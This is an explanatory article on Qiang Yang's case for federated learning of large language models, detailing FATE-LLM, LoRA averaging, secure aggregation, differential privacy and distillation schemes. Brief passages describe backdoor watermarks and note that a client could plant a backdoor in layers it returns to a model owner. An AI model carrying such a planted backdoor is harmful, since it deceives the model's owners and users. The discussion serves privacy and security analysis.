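# Qiang Yang on the risks of large AI models and federated learning as a remedy

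## Yang's three worries about large models

Qiang Yang (杨强, born in Beijing in 1963) is a Hong Kong computer scientist who helped to establish federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one model together while each keeps its own data. Since 2023, Yang and various co-authors have applied the method to foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. They focus mainly on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The work responds to three worries: that large models put private data at risk, that developers are using up the public data they train on, and that training costs too much for smaller firms to take part. The proposed remedy is to train models where the data is already kept.

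### From transfer learning to WeBank

*Prof. YANG Qiang*, a staff profile at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), lists a first degree in astrophysics from Peking University, then two master's degrees and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Maryland. Yang later taught in Canada and at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and was the founding head of Noah's Ark Lab, a research laboratory of the telecoms company Huawei.

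Yang first became widely known for transfer learning, reusing what a model has learned on one task to do better on another, usually one with too little data of its own. Its most common form today is fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on data for a particular task or field. Federated learning came later. Brendan McMahan and colleagues published its core averaging method in 2017. Two years later, "Federated Machine Learning: Concept and Applications", by Yang, Yang Liu, Tianjian Chen and Yongxin Tong, extended the idea to institutions that hold different kinds of information. The paper won a Frontiers of Science Award in 2025, and PolyU quotes a citation that credits it with pioneering work on both "horizontal and vertical" methods.

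Much of this work took place at WeBank, an online bank that Tencent founded in 2014. Yang moved there from HKUST, according to China Banking News's *WeBank Appoints Yang Qiang as Chief AI Officer*. Yang (2022) opened *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a set of slides from December 2022, by asking whether a loan applicant already had loans from other banks and whether the application was a fraud. No single lender can answer the first question from its own files. By then WeBank had tried federated learning on real data. It ran a pilot with a national centre for electronic invoices and built a federated model for credit rating, according to DigFin's *Tencent's WeBank applying "federated learning" in A.I*. "The invoice information is secret," said Chen Tianjian, then deputy head of the bank's AI department.

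Such projects run on FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler), an open-source platform that Yang's later proposals for language models also use. VMware (2023) counted more than 1,000 enterprises and 400 universities in the FATE community. VMware was itself a participant, as chair of FATE's development committee, and community members do not necessarily run the software in production.

Yang joined PolyU on 1 April 2025, after working at WeBank. According to PolyU's *Welcome On Board* (2025), Yang took up a half-time chair in artificial intelligence, the new post of Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, and the directorship of the university's Academy for Artificial Intelligence. Yang also directs the academy's Research Institute for Federated Learning with Yang Liu.

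Yang has a professional interest in federated learning. Yang has been a senior officer of a bank that wanted to learn from data it could not buy or copy, and now helps run an institute devoted to federated learning, which makes this possible. The argument that models should be trained where the data is already held also supports the use of software that Yang's colleagues maintain. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to seek evidence from people with no stake in the answer.

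### How federated learning works

The simplest arrangement has one server and multiple clients, which hold the private data. The clients can be phones, but in Yang's work they are usually banks, hospitals or companies. The server starts each round by sending every client a copy of the current model. Each client trains its copy for a while on its own records, which never leave the client, and sends back the changed parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The server combines these into one new model and starts the next round.

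Combining usually means taking a weighted average, in which a client with more examples counts for more. Suppose that there are two clients and that, after local training, the first holds some parameter at 0.2 and the second holds the same parameter at 0.6. The first trained on 100 examples and the second on 300. The server computes

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / (100 + 300) = (20 + 180) / 400 = 0.5

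and both clients start the next round from 0.5. An unweighted average would have given 0.4, as if the small client's evidence were worth as much as the large one's. The server does the same for every parameter under training, and a language model may have billions of them.

The clients' results are weighted by number of examples because the average error over all 400 examples equals one quarter of the first client's average error plus three quarters of the second's. So if each client takes a single training step over all its examples, from the same starting point and with the same step size, the weighted average of the two results is exactly what a central computer would get by taking that step on all 400 examples. In practice, clients take many steps before they report, because sending parameters back and forth is slow. The equality then holds only approximately, and it gets worse the more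 the clients' data differ, because each client's copy of the model drifts towards what suits its own records. The average of two models that each fit their own data well may not fit either client's data well.

The server in this example receives the numbers 0.2 and 0.6 but none of the 400 records. This improves privacy, but the numbers are computed from the records and may still reveal information about them. Practitioners therefore often add secure aggregation, a protocol that would give the server only the sum, 20 + 180 = 200.

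This kind of averaging suits the horizontal case, in which clients hold the same kind of information about different people. Yang's 2022 slides give the example of hospitals building a joint model for early detection of illness. They also describe a vertical case, in which a bank has certain people's credit histories and a media company has data on the same people's online behavior. Neither has a complete example to train on, so neither can produce a full model to average, and they have to exchange protected intermediate results instead. The proposals for language models start from the horizontal case.

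### The worries, and who stated them

The fullest early statement of Yang's worries about large models is *FATE-LLM* (Fan, Kang and colleagues, October 2023), which presents a version of FATE for fine-tuning language models. Yang is the last of its seven authors, all of whom gave WeBank as an affiliation. The paper names two main obstacles to using large models in business. Training takes more computing resources than small and medium-sized companies can obtain, and it needs a great deal of public data, "which may run out soon". Companies hold plenty of good data, but the paper makes privacy a condition of any solution, so a joint system must use that data without exposing it.

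For the concern that data is running out, the seven authors cited a 2022 forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues and made no estimate of their own. Their abstract describes a different problem, a need for high-quality data that is "often scattered among enterprises". Scattered data can still be plentiful, and data could run out even if one company held it all. In this circle, the concern about scattered data is much older. FATE's list of talks and papers (*资料*) includes slides from a 2019 conference titled "GDPR, Data Shortage and AI", which refers to the European Union's data protection law. Before large language models arrived, "data shortage" in such a title would most naturally have meant that a given firm had too little data because the law kept it from collecting more. By 2023 the phrase could also mean that the whole world might run short of text.

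The worry about leaks has two forms. A customer may give confidential material to a model's provider by typing it into a prompt, or a model may absorb private records in training and later reveal them. Yang's 2022 slides deal with an older form of the problem, in which one business must not pass its customers' records to another. In their example, a bank wants to advertise to people with a good credit history, but "the data cannot be given to media companies". In 2023, Fan and colleagues wrote that gathering data on a central server carries systemic privacy risks, and they offered FATE-LLM as a protection "during training and inference", inference being the stage at which people use a finished model. But they left the efficient protection of users' prompts to future research and described no case of a language model revealing private text.

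The worry about cost is easily overstated. Fan and colleagues wrote that the expense of training keeps smaller companies from adopting large models. This conflates training with adoption, since a company can pay for access to a model without training one. The claim that a few rich firms will dominate the field appears neither in their paper nor in the published summaries of Yang's talks and interviews from 2024 to 2026. DigFin's *What is Federated AI?*, an earlier glossary entry that draws on Yang, includes a related point about data in finance: a very large bank or insurer may have enough data to manage alone while, in DigFin's words, "mid-sized players don't".

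Hongxia Yang (杨红霞), the executive director of the same academy, does advocate the strong version. On 16 September 2026 she told a finance forum in Guangzhou that it would be extremely frightening if a few companies came to hold the data of every business and every person, according to the Phoenix news site (凤凰网) report *香港AI专家杨红霞：如果所有数据被几家公司掌握将极其恐怖* (2026). The project on collaborative generative AI, which PolyU presents as a response to "GPU monopolies", is also hers and not Qiang Yang's. Like him, she wants data to stay with its owners, but she relies on merging finished models and on cheaper, low-precision training. Qiang Yang's third worry, so far as the record goes, is about exclusion. He does not argue in any of the papers and talks described here that exclusion leads to domination, though one could argue that it does, since everyone else must rent large models if only a few can afford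 to train them.

### What the later papers and talks added

Over the next two years, Yang's argument developed mainly in its treatment of federated learning as a remedy. *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* (Ren, Yu et al., April 2024), which lists Yang as the last of twelve authors, surveys work on combining federated learning with foundation models. It gives the purposes of the combination as privacy, decentralisation of data and computational efficiency, which is close to the 2023 list without the worry about public data.

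On 22 June 2024 Yang gave a public lecture in Shenzhen on large models and federated learning. According to the invitation, HKUST EMBA's *探索大模型新纪元,与杨强教授共话AI未来!* (2024), Yang's team was combining the two to address the problems of data supply and data security that large models bring. Those are two of the three worries, in an organiser's words. Yang's own surviving words are calmer. The abstract of an undated lecture, HKUST's *Trustworthy Federated Learning and Federated Large Language Models*, outlines a research programme and does not warn about large models. It places federated learning "at the intersection of AI and privacy computing" and says that the task ahead is to make it more trustworthy, effective and efficient.

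A larger change came in February 2025 with *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025), a many-authored paper for which Yang was a corresponding author. In this paper, clients no longer just fine-tune the foundation model. It also exchanges knowledge with their domain models, the usually smaller models that institutions hold for their own fields, and each side is sometimes the teacher and sometimes the student. The ten problems include the use of private data and the drift between clients whose data differ. They also include how to reward institutions for taking part and how to make a model forget data that its owner withdraws, practical matters that the 2023 paper hardly touched. The paper thus treats much of what a working federation among competitors would need as unsolved.

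Yang presented the programme at a workshop affiliated with the machine learning conference ICML, in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, in a talk called "Federated Learning meets Large Language Models". According to PolyU's *Prof. Yang Qiang gave an in-depth presentation on federated learning* (2025), Yang discussed pairing pre-trained language models with domain models, collaborations with financial institutions inside and outside China, joint scientific research, and open-source tools. The new topic was "agentic federated learning", in which developers use large language models to build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) at the edge of a network, close to where data arises. Clients would then do a wider range of things, but they would also have much more to protect, since an agent handles private material every time it acts, not only when it trains. PolyU's account describes the idea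 but gives no design.

By June 2026 the subject had shifted again. Yang spoke to the Taiwanese magazine *Global Views Monthly* (遠見), and PolyU's *Professor Yang Qiang Featured in Global Views Monthly Interview* (2026) highlights the obstacles to putting AI into practical use and the education of students who will work with it, but mentions none of the three worries.

### One conclusion from three premises

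Together, the three worries make a fairly strong argument for federated learning. If public text is running short, further improvement has to draw on data that is not public. Banks, hospitals and companies hold that data separately, and law, secrecy or rivalry stops them from sharing it. Most of them cannot afford to train a large model alone, and many would have too few examples even if they could. Anyone who wants to train on this data therefore has to run the training where the data is held.

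Of the three worries, confidentiality gives the strongest reason for federated learning. Even if the supply of public text were endless, a hospital's records would still be worth learning from and would still have to stay in the hospital. The scarcity of public text makes the case more urgent but doesn't change its logic. Cost supports the case less well. Federated learning divides the work of training among the participants, but in the basic scheme every client must still be able to train a full copy of the model, which a small company cannot do with a large language model. Fan and colleagues address this problem by having each client train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

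## FATE-LLM: fine-tuning a shared language model without pooling data

FATE-LLM is open-source software that implements the adapter idea. The FATE community released it in April 2023, six months before Fan and colleagues published their paper on it. The first version supported seven fairly small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. The simplest of the paper's four training schemes is FedHomoLLM, in which every client holds the same model. The other three schemes connect different models.

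### One round with identical models

Before training, each client installs a copy of the foundation model and attaches an adapter that starts with the same values on every client. Each round runs as in ordinary federated learning, except that the clients train only the adapter and disguise its values before uploading them for averaging. Every calculation uses the foundation model, but training does not change it.

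The server handles only the parameters that the clients train, so it needs neither a copy of the foundation model nor a graphics processor (GPU). In a tutorial for FATE, two clients train GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The adapters contain 1.79 million parameters, about 1.4% of the model's 124 million. The clients also train a small output layer that uses GPT-2's calculations to classify each review, and they upload it because FATE averages every trainable parameter.

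### What LoRA saves

The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model does most of its work with weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning would adjust them all. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

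new W = W + B × A

At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. Their product has the same shape as W but can change it in only eight independent directions, which is often enough to adapt a model to a single task. B starts as all zeros, so at first the correction is zero and the model behaves as before.

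The client uploads much less and also needs less memory, because training stores extra values only for the parameters that change. But it must still hold the frozen model in memory. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured about 52 gigabytes of GPU memory for full fine-tuning of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2-7B. Adapters reduce that figure, but the frozen parameters alone take up 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and most phones and similar devices have 4 to 12 gigabytes of memory. LoRA therefore makes federated fine-tuning feasible for a bank with its own computing centre, but it is less help to the small companies that Fan and colleagues wanted to include.

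### The flaw in averaging the factors

FATE averages B and A separately, but the model uses their product, and the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products. Suppose each factor is a single number, and one client finishes the round with B = 1 and A = 1 while the other finishes with B = 3 and A = 3. Their corrections are 1 and 9, which average to 5. The server instead averages each factor to 2, which gives a correction of 4.

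For two equally weighted clients, the error is always

¼ × (B₁ − B₂) × (A₁ − A₂)

which here is ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1. It disappears if the clients agree on either factor and grows as they move apart. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, accordingly expected it to matter most when clients train for many steps between uploads and when their data differ. Federations of real institutions are likely to meet both conditions.

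The server can't average the products instead, because each client's correction has rank 8 and the average of ten can have rank 80, which is too high to fit into rank-8 factors. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every client the same random A and freezing it, so that only B changes. This makes the average exact and halves the upload, but it restricts what the adapter can learn. Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024), in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, keep both factors trainable and add the error to the frozen weights. In the example, the clients would continue from 2 and 2, and the missing 1 would go into W. This requires a larger download, which grows with the number of clients.

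Another option is to average the products and compress the result back to the original rank. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026), this kept 94.6% of the average correction, measured by "singular-value energy". However, compression may give the clients factors quite different from the ones they were training. In a three-client test in *FedPA-LoRA* (2026), plain averaging had a larger error than ordinary compression but changed the clients' factors the least.

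The flaw's practical effect is less clear than the arithmetic behind it. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B with three clients, a random split of the data and a single round of averaging. Average accuracy on eight tests of common-sense reasoning was 83.57% with plain averaging, 85.99% with their correction and 86.37% with pooled data. Freezing A gave the lowest accuracy, 77.35%. *CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller model and 25 clients whose data differed, with ten clients taking part in each round. Plain averaging scored 76.69%, while three methods designed to remove the error scored between 75.5% and 76.0%.

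Two of those three methods train only one factor of a given matrix at a time, and the loss of flexibility may have outweighed the gain in accuracy. Ma and colleagues' method reached 79.73%. It pairs each column of B with the matching row of A, and in every round all clients train one member of each pair and freeze the other. Both factors can then change in the same round without producing an error. Each team was testing its own method, but both found that plain averaging could be improved on. Fan and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

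### Protecting the uploads

Secure aggregation hides the separate updates from the server, which could otherwise search them for private information, as NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains. The version in FATE's *Homo Framework* uses random padding. Each pair of clients first agrees on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard method that works even if others are listening. The pair then uses the secret to generate the same random numbers, which one client adds to its upload and the other subtracts.

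In the earlier example of federated averaging, the server needed only the sum of 20 and 180. If the random number is 57, the server receives 77 and 123, which still add up to 200. But each client knows its own contribution, so when only two take part, the first can subtract 20 from 200 and learn the other's 180. The padding protects clients from one another only when more than two take part and the others don't combine what they know.

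Secure aggregation also conflicts with some fixes for the averaging flaw. To average the products, the server has to multiply each client's B by the same client's A, which it can't do if it has only sums. The clients could upload the full products instead, but these are as large as W, so uploading them would cancel the saving from LoRA. Freezing A avoids the conflict, as does Ma and colleagues' scheme, because the server then needs only a plain sum of the factors.

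Multi-party computation is the wider family of methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In NIST's example, each participant splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to every other participant. Each then adds up the shares it holds and sends only the total to the server, which combines the totals into the sum of all updates. This hides the individual updates too, but in its simple form participants must send each other far more data.

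All these methods hide the separate updates, not the average, and they do nothing about private text that the finished model may have memorised. Differential privacy is meant to limit that risk. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′) + δ

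If we ignore the tiny δ, an ε of 0.1 means that one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. An ε of 6 allows a factor of about 400, which is a much weaker guarantee. The training program satisfies the definition by limiting how far any one example can move the parameters and then adding random noise. If the clients don't trust the server, they must add the noise themselves before uploading.

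Noise is a particular problem for LoRA because the noise in B multiplies the noise in A. Sun and colleagues estimated that in a typical training run with ε = 6, noise disturbs LoRA about three times as much as full fine-tuning. Freezing A removes the multiplication. The effect depends on the amount of noise. In a synthetic example in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), small amounts disturbed LoRA less than full fine-tuning, and large amounts disturbed it more. The number of clients also matters. According to MindSpore's *Horizontal FL-Pairwise encryption training*, documentation for another federated system, accuracy suffers greatly when few clients take part, because the noise averages out over fewer uploads. This could affect a federation of banks or hospitals, which may have only a handful of members.

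### Watermarks as proof of part-ownership

Companies that train a model together also need a way to show that they partly own it if a member or an outsider takes a copy. FATE-LLM uses FedIPR for this, an earlier method that Yang co-authored. During local training, each client embeds a private watermark in the parameters it will upload. The watermark is meant to survive averaging, so that the client can later find it in the shared model and claim part-ownership without revealing its training data.

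FederatedAI's release notes, *Releases*, list two kinds of watermark from September 2023. With a backdoor watermark, the client trains the model to give prearranged answers to a few secret inputs, which it can later test on a suspected copy. A feature-based watermark is a secret pattern in the model's parameters, so checking it requires access to them. The built-in models for feature-based watermarks were two image classifiers and two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2. A watermark can support a claim after a theft, but it can't prevent copying or determine how large each member's share should be.

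### The 2023 experiment

Fan and colleagues tested FedHomoLLM by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese–English model with about six billion parameters, to write advertising copy. They split a public dataset at random between two simulated clients, each with 57,000 examples and eight GPUs, and trained for five passes over the data. For comparison, they trained the model on each client's data alone and on all the data together.

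They used LoRA and, separately, P-Tuning-v2, which trains extra input vectors for the model's layers. The scores measure overlap with reference texts, and higher is better. Rouge-1 counts matching single words, Rouge-2 counts matching pairs of words, Rouge-L measures the longest sequence in common, and BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words.

| Method and measure | Federated | Pooled data | Client 1 alone | Client 2 alone |
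|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, Rouge-1 | 32.33 | 32.38 | 31.82 | 31.76 |
| LoRA, Rouge-2 | 7.74 | 8.15 | 7.85 | 7.77 |
| LoRA, Rouge-L | 25.60 | 25.83 | 25.41 | 25.40 |
| LoRA, BLEU-4 | 8.34 | 8.73 | 8.34 | 8.37 |
| P-Tuning-v2, Rouge-1 | 32.23 | 32.18 | 31.36 | 31.18 |
| P-Tuning-v2, Rouge-2 | 7.64 | 8.05 | 7.47 | 7.48 |
| P-Tuning-v2, Rouge-L | 25.85 | 26.01 | 25.45 | 25.23 |
| P-Tuning-v2, BLEU-4 | 8.49 | 8.85 | 8.33 | 8.22 |

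With P-Tuning-v2, federated training beat both clients on all four measures. With LoRA, it beat both on Rouge-1 and Rouge-L, fell below both on Rouge-2 and scored between them on BLEU-4. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so the mixed LoRA result may be due to chance. The reduction in communication is much clearer. LoRA sent 0.058% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would have, and P-Tuning-v2 sent 0.475%.

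The random split gave both clients the same kind of data, which keeps their adapters close together and the averaging error small. But this similarity also left little to gain from federated training, since even pooling all the data raised LoRA's Rouge-1 score by only 0.56 points over the better client. A hospital with few cases of a disease might benefit far more from joining a federation, or might end up with a worse model because its adapter was averaged with adapters trained on different kinds of data. Wu and colleagues report that adapters fall further behind full fine-tuning as clients' data become less alike.

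Fan and colleagues did not test clients with dissimilar data or use more than two clients, although VMware's 2023 slides on FATE advertised support for more than 30 participants. They also did not attack the model to see whether it leaked private text, or report how much the privacy protections and watermarks reduced accuracy. The experiment shows that federated fine-tuning of a six-billion-parameter model works and needs little communication, but it is not evidence that the process is private.

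### The software since 2023

FATE-LLM soon moved on to larger models. According to FederatedAI's release notes, it added ChatGLM-6B in May 2023, LLaMA-7B in June, and ChatGLM2-6B and Bloom-7B1 in September. Version 2.0, in March 2024, introduced FedKSeed, which tunes all of a model's parameters while sending less than 18 kilobytes. Most of the other additions that year were for transferring knowledge between large and small models or protecting users' prompts.

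Version 2.2.0 of Fan and colleagues' Python package came out in August 2024 and was still the only release available for download on 2 December 2026. Work on the code continued, however. The project now includes code for *PPC-GPT* (2025), a method of compressing language models that the release notes do not list, and SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded a change to the software in about March 2026. SourcePulse also counted only 262 stars, a rough measure of interest on GitHub, and no new issues or proposed changes in the preceding month. The main worked example in the project's guide still uses ChatGLM3-6B, a small model from 2023.

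Neither the guide nor the release notes name an organisation that uses FATE-LLM in production. VMware's engineers published a walk-through, Wang's *Practical FATE-LLM Task with KubeFATE*, but it describes an example job, not a working service.

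## Joining a large model to small private ones

FedHomoLLM requires every client to hold a copy of the foundation model, which rules out models that their owners keep secret. *Grounding Foundation Models through Federated Transfer Learning* (Kang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting deadlock. A hospital could send its records to the model's owner for fine-tuning, but this would expose patients' data. The owner could send the model to the hospital, but would then lose control of it, and the hospital might not have the computers to train it. A server can't average the owner's model with the hospital's own domain model either, because the two differ in size and design. Yang was the last of the paper's six authors, and *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* published it in August 2025.

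The paper's solution is federated transfer learning, in which parties with different data, tasks or models share knowledge. They exchange things like adapters or a model's answers to public questions, rather than records or whole models.

### Three settings and one formula

The framework has a server with a foundation model and K clients, each with private data and usually a domain model. Training can aim to improve the clients' models, the server's model, or both. In simplified form, the parties try to minimise

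p_S × L_S + p₁ × L₁ + … + p_K × L_K + η × ε_p, while keeping ε_p ≤ ξ

L_S is the loss, or average error, on the server's own task, and L₁ to L_K are the losses on the clients' data. The weights p_S and p₁ to p_K set how much each loss counts. ε_p measures how much private information leaks, η sets how heavily the parties penalize leakage, and ξ is the most leakage they will accept. The three settings differ in which models training is meant to improve. If the aim is only to improve the clients' models, the server's loss is left out.

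Suppose that a company with a large model works with two hospitals on summarising discharge letters. They give the company's task a weight of 0.5 and each hospital's a weight of 0.25, and set both η and ξ at 0.2. If the hospitals send detailed updates, the losses are 0.8 for the company and 1.0 and 1.2 for the hospitals, and the leakage is 0.4. The total is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.03

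If the hospitals add noise, the losses rise to 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4, the leakage falls to 0.1, and the total is 1.12. The detailed updates have the lower total, but their leakage is over the limit, so the hospitals must add the noise.

Kang and colleagues offer two measures of leakage. One is based on differential privacy, and the other compares what an attacker believes about a client's data before and after seeing the messages. The second measure is zero if the messages don't change those beliefs. In both cases ε_p is an average over the clients, so the limit does not guarantee that each one is protected. If three hospitals leak 0.1 each and a fourth leaks 0.8, the average is 0.275, which would satisfy a limit of 0.3.

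Most of the work that Kang and colleagues reviewed aimed to improve clients' models. In one common method, a client sends questions to a large model and trains its own model on the answers and explanations. The questions may contain private text, and Kang's team warned that research on this method had mostly ignored the problem. They found few studies that tried to improve the server's model, and they called improving both sides at once "rarely explored".

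### Distillation between unequal clients

Much of this work relies on knowledge distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). A language model's output is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Suppose a sentence begins "The patient is allergic to" and the correct next word is "penicillin". Ordinary training gives the student only that word. A teacher might give penicillin a probability of 0.7, aspirin 0.2 and latex 0.1, so the student also learns that aspirin is more likely than latex.

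A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of t × ln(t/s) over all the possible words, where t is the teacher's probability and s the student's. If the student gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.10

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The calculation doesn't use the models' parameters, so the teacher and student can have quite different designs.

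FATE-LLM's FedHeteroLLM scheme uses distillation for clients that differ in the size of model they can run. Each client distils its own model into a smaller one and uploads only the small model's adapter or trained prompt. The rest of the round runs as in FedHomoLLM. The small models must all share the same design, but the clients' own models can differ.

No client sees another client's records or larger model, and the server sees only the combined upload. But the small models learn from larger models that may have memorized private records, so traces of those records could reach every participant through the averaged model. Fan and colleagues described the scheme in only a few sentences in 2023. They did not test it or explain how the shared small model would improve each client's larger one.

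### Offsite tuning

Offsite tuning lets a client help improve a large model without receiving all of it. Xiao, Lin and Han developed the method at MIT and described it in *Offsite-Tuning* (2023). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the owner selects the two nearest the input and the two nearest the output for the client to train. Xiao and colleagues call these layers adapters, although they are already part of the model.

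The owner then makes a stand-in for the middle layers by dropping many of them at regular intervals. OPT-1.3B, for example, has 24 layers, and its stand-in kept eight of the middle 20. If the owner has enough computing power, it can also use distillation to make the stand-in behave more like the layers it replaces. The client receives the end layers and the stand-in, trains only the end layers on its private data, and returns them to the owner, which puts them into the full model.

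The stand-in has to be good enough to guide the training but too poor to replace the real model. Xiao and colleagues therefore wanted the full model with the returned layers to beat both the untuned full model and the tuned stand-in, and to come close to ordinary fine-tuning. These are some of their accuracy scores for OPT-1.3B, in per cent:

| Test | Full model, untuned | Tuned stand-in | Full model with returned layers | Full fine-tuning |
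|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.4 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 56.9 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| SciQ | 84.4 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| RACE | 34.2 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 37.0 |

Withholding the middle layers protected the owner on OpenBookQA, where the stand-in scored more than four points below the full model. On SciQ and RACE, a client could have kept the tuned stand-in and done almost as well without the owner. The gaps were much larger for OPT-6.7B, whose stand-in scored 74.7% on SciQ against the full model's 91.9%, but that stand-in was made without distillation and was much weaker to begin with.

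Combined with LoRA, the method also halved the memory needed to tune OPT-1.3B, from about 12.5 to 6.2 gigabytes. But the stand-in still has about a third of the middle layers, so for GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes, a client would need more than 100 gigabytes just to hold the stand-in.

FATE-LLM's FedOST scheme extends offsite tuning to several clients. The server averages the clients' end layers through secure aggregation. Fan and colleagues say the result should also suit clients that did not take part, since it draws on several institutions' data, but they did not test this either.

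In the original version, the owner sees one client's trained layers and may be able to reconstruct private data from them, as Kang and colleagues point out. Secure aggregation reduces this risk when there are more than two clients. The clients learn the exact parameters of the end layers and a rough version of the rest. Xiao and colleagues left open whether someone could rebuild the full model from this information. A client could also plant a backdoor in its layers, which the owner would install in the full model.

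Even if the training is private, the improved model stays with its owner. A hospital that wants to use it must still send patients' details in prompts, a problem that Xiao and colleagues left to other methods.

### Mutual distillation

FedCoLLM, the last of FATE-LLM's four schemes, improves both sides. The clients and the server all hold the same small model, and the server also has a large one. Each round begins as in FedHomoLLM, with the small model in place of the foundation model. The server then runs the large model and the averaged small model on an auxiliary dataset of its own. Each model learns from the correct answers and from the other's outputs, by minimising

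error on the correct answers + λ × divergence from the other model's outputs

where λ sets how much the other model's opinion counts. The server sends the small model's improved adapter to the clients, and the next round begins.

Only the small model's adapter passes between the clients and the server, so FedCoLLM protects the large model's parameters better than offsite tuning does. Distillation still gives the clients some of the large model's ability, and they can use their improved model without sending prompts to the server. The server gets a working model trained on the clients' records. Secure aggregation hides which client contributed what, but the server can query the averaged model any number of times. *Federated Co-tuning Framework for Large and Small Language Models* (Fan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes the shared knowledge as "non-sensitive" but reports no attempt to extract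 private text from it.

The scheme also requires every client to use the same small model. *FedMKT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, June 2024) removes this restriction. All the parties share a public dataset with correct answers. Each client trains its own model on private data, runs it on the public examples, and uploads its output scores and its error on each example. The server learns from these and sends back the large model's outputs and errors, which the clients learn from in turn. The server and clients do not exchange any model parameters.

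Models also split text into different units. Bloom treats "utilize" as one unit, while LLaMA splits it into "util" and "ize", so their outputs do not line up. FedMKT matches each unit in one model's vocabulary to the unit in the other's that is the fewest letter changes away, then finds the best alignment for the whole sentence.

The server also decides, for each example, whether the large model should learn from a client, which it does only if the client's error is lower. Suppose that four clients have errors of 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 and 0.8 on some example. The large model learns from the second client if its own error is 0.7, but from none of them if its error is 0.5. Clients use the same rule to decide when to learn from the large model. This keeps a poor model from making a better one worse, but the server has to see each client's results separately, which secure aggregation would prevent. Fan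 and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that the outputs do not compromise private data. Kang and colleagues had already described an attack by Takahashi and colleagues that tries to infer private data by comparing the outputs of a client's model with those of the server's.

### What the 2024 tests found

The main FedMKT test paired a server running LLaMA2-7B with four clients, each running a different model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It covered eight tasks. Six are question-answering tasks scored by accuracy, and the other two, S-NI (following instructions) and DialogSum (summarising conversations), are scored by Rouge-L. The client scores below are averages over the four client models, calculated from the paper's results.

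| Task | Clients, trained alone | Clients, FedMKT | Server, untuned | Server, FedMKT | Server, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 60.5 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 82.3 | 85.9 |
| WIC | 55.3 | 59.6 | 50.3 | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| BoolQ | 71.2 | 74.6 | 70.1 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.0 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 58.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.5 | 29.1 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
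| S-NI | 24.5 | 30.7 | 12.0 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| DialogSum | 19.2 | 20.2 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 27.7 |

Every client did better with FedMKT than alone on every task. It is unclear whether the server's gains, which look even more impressive, came from the clients, because the server also trained on the correct answers in the public dataset. The paper's baselines do not include a server trained on that dataset alone.

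Another of the paper's experiments suggests that most of the server's improvement came from the public data. It compared one client with four clients using the same small model, on CommonsenseQA and the two ARC tests. With one LLaMA2-1.3B client, the server scored 69.0, 45.9 and 74.8. With four, it scored 68.8, 46.2 and 74.9. The results with OPT-1.3B clients were similar, and across all six comparisons, adding three clients changed the server's score by at most 0.4 points. Pooling four clients' data instead of one's raised the server's score by 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the extra data was useful, but FedMKT seems to have passed on little of that benefit.

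The one-client tests also compared FedMKT with a version in which knowledge passed only from the large model to the small one. Passing knowledge both ways raised the client's accuracy by 0.08 to 1.6 points more, and by no more than 0.1 in three of the six comparisons. Most of the client's benefit therefore came from the one-way transfer or from the public data.

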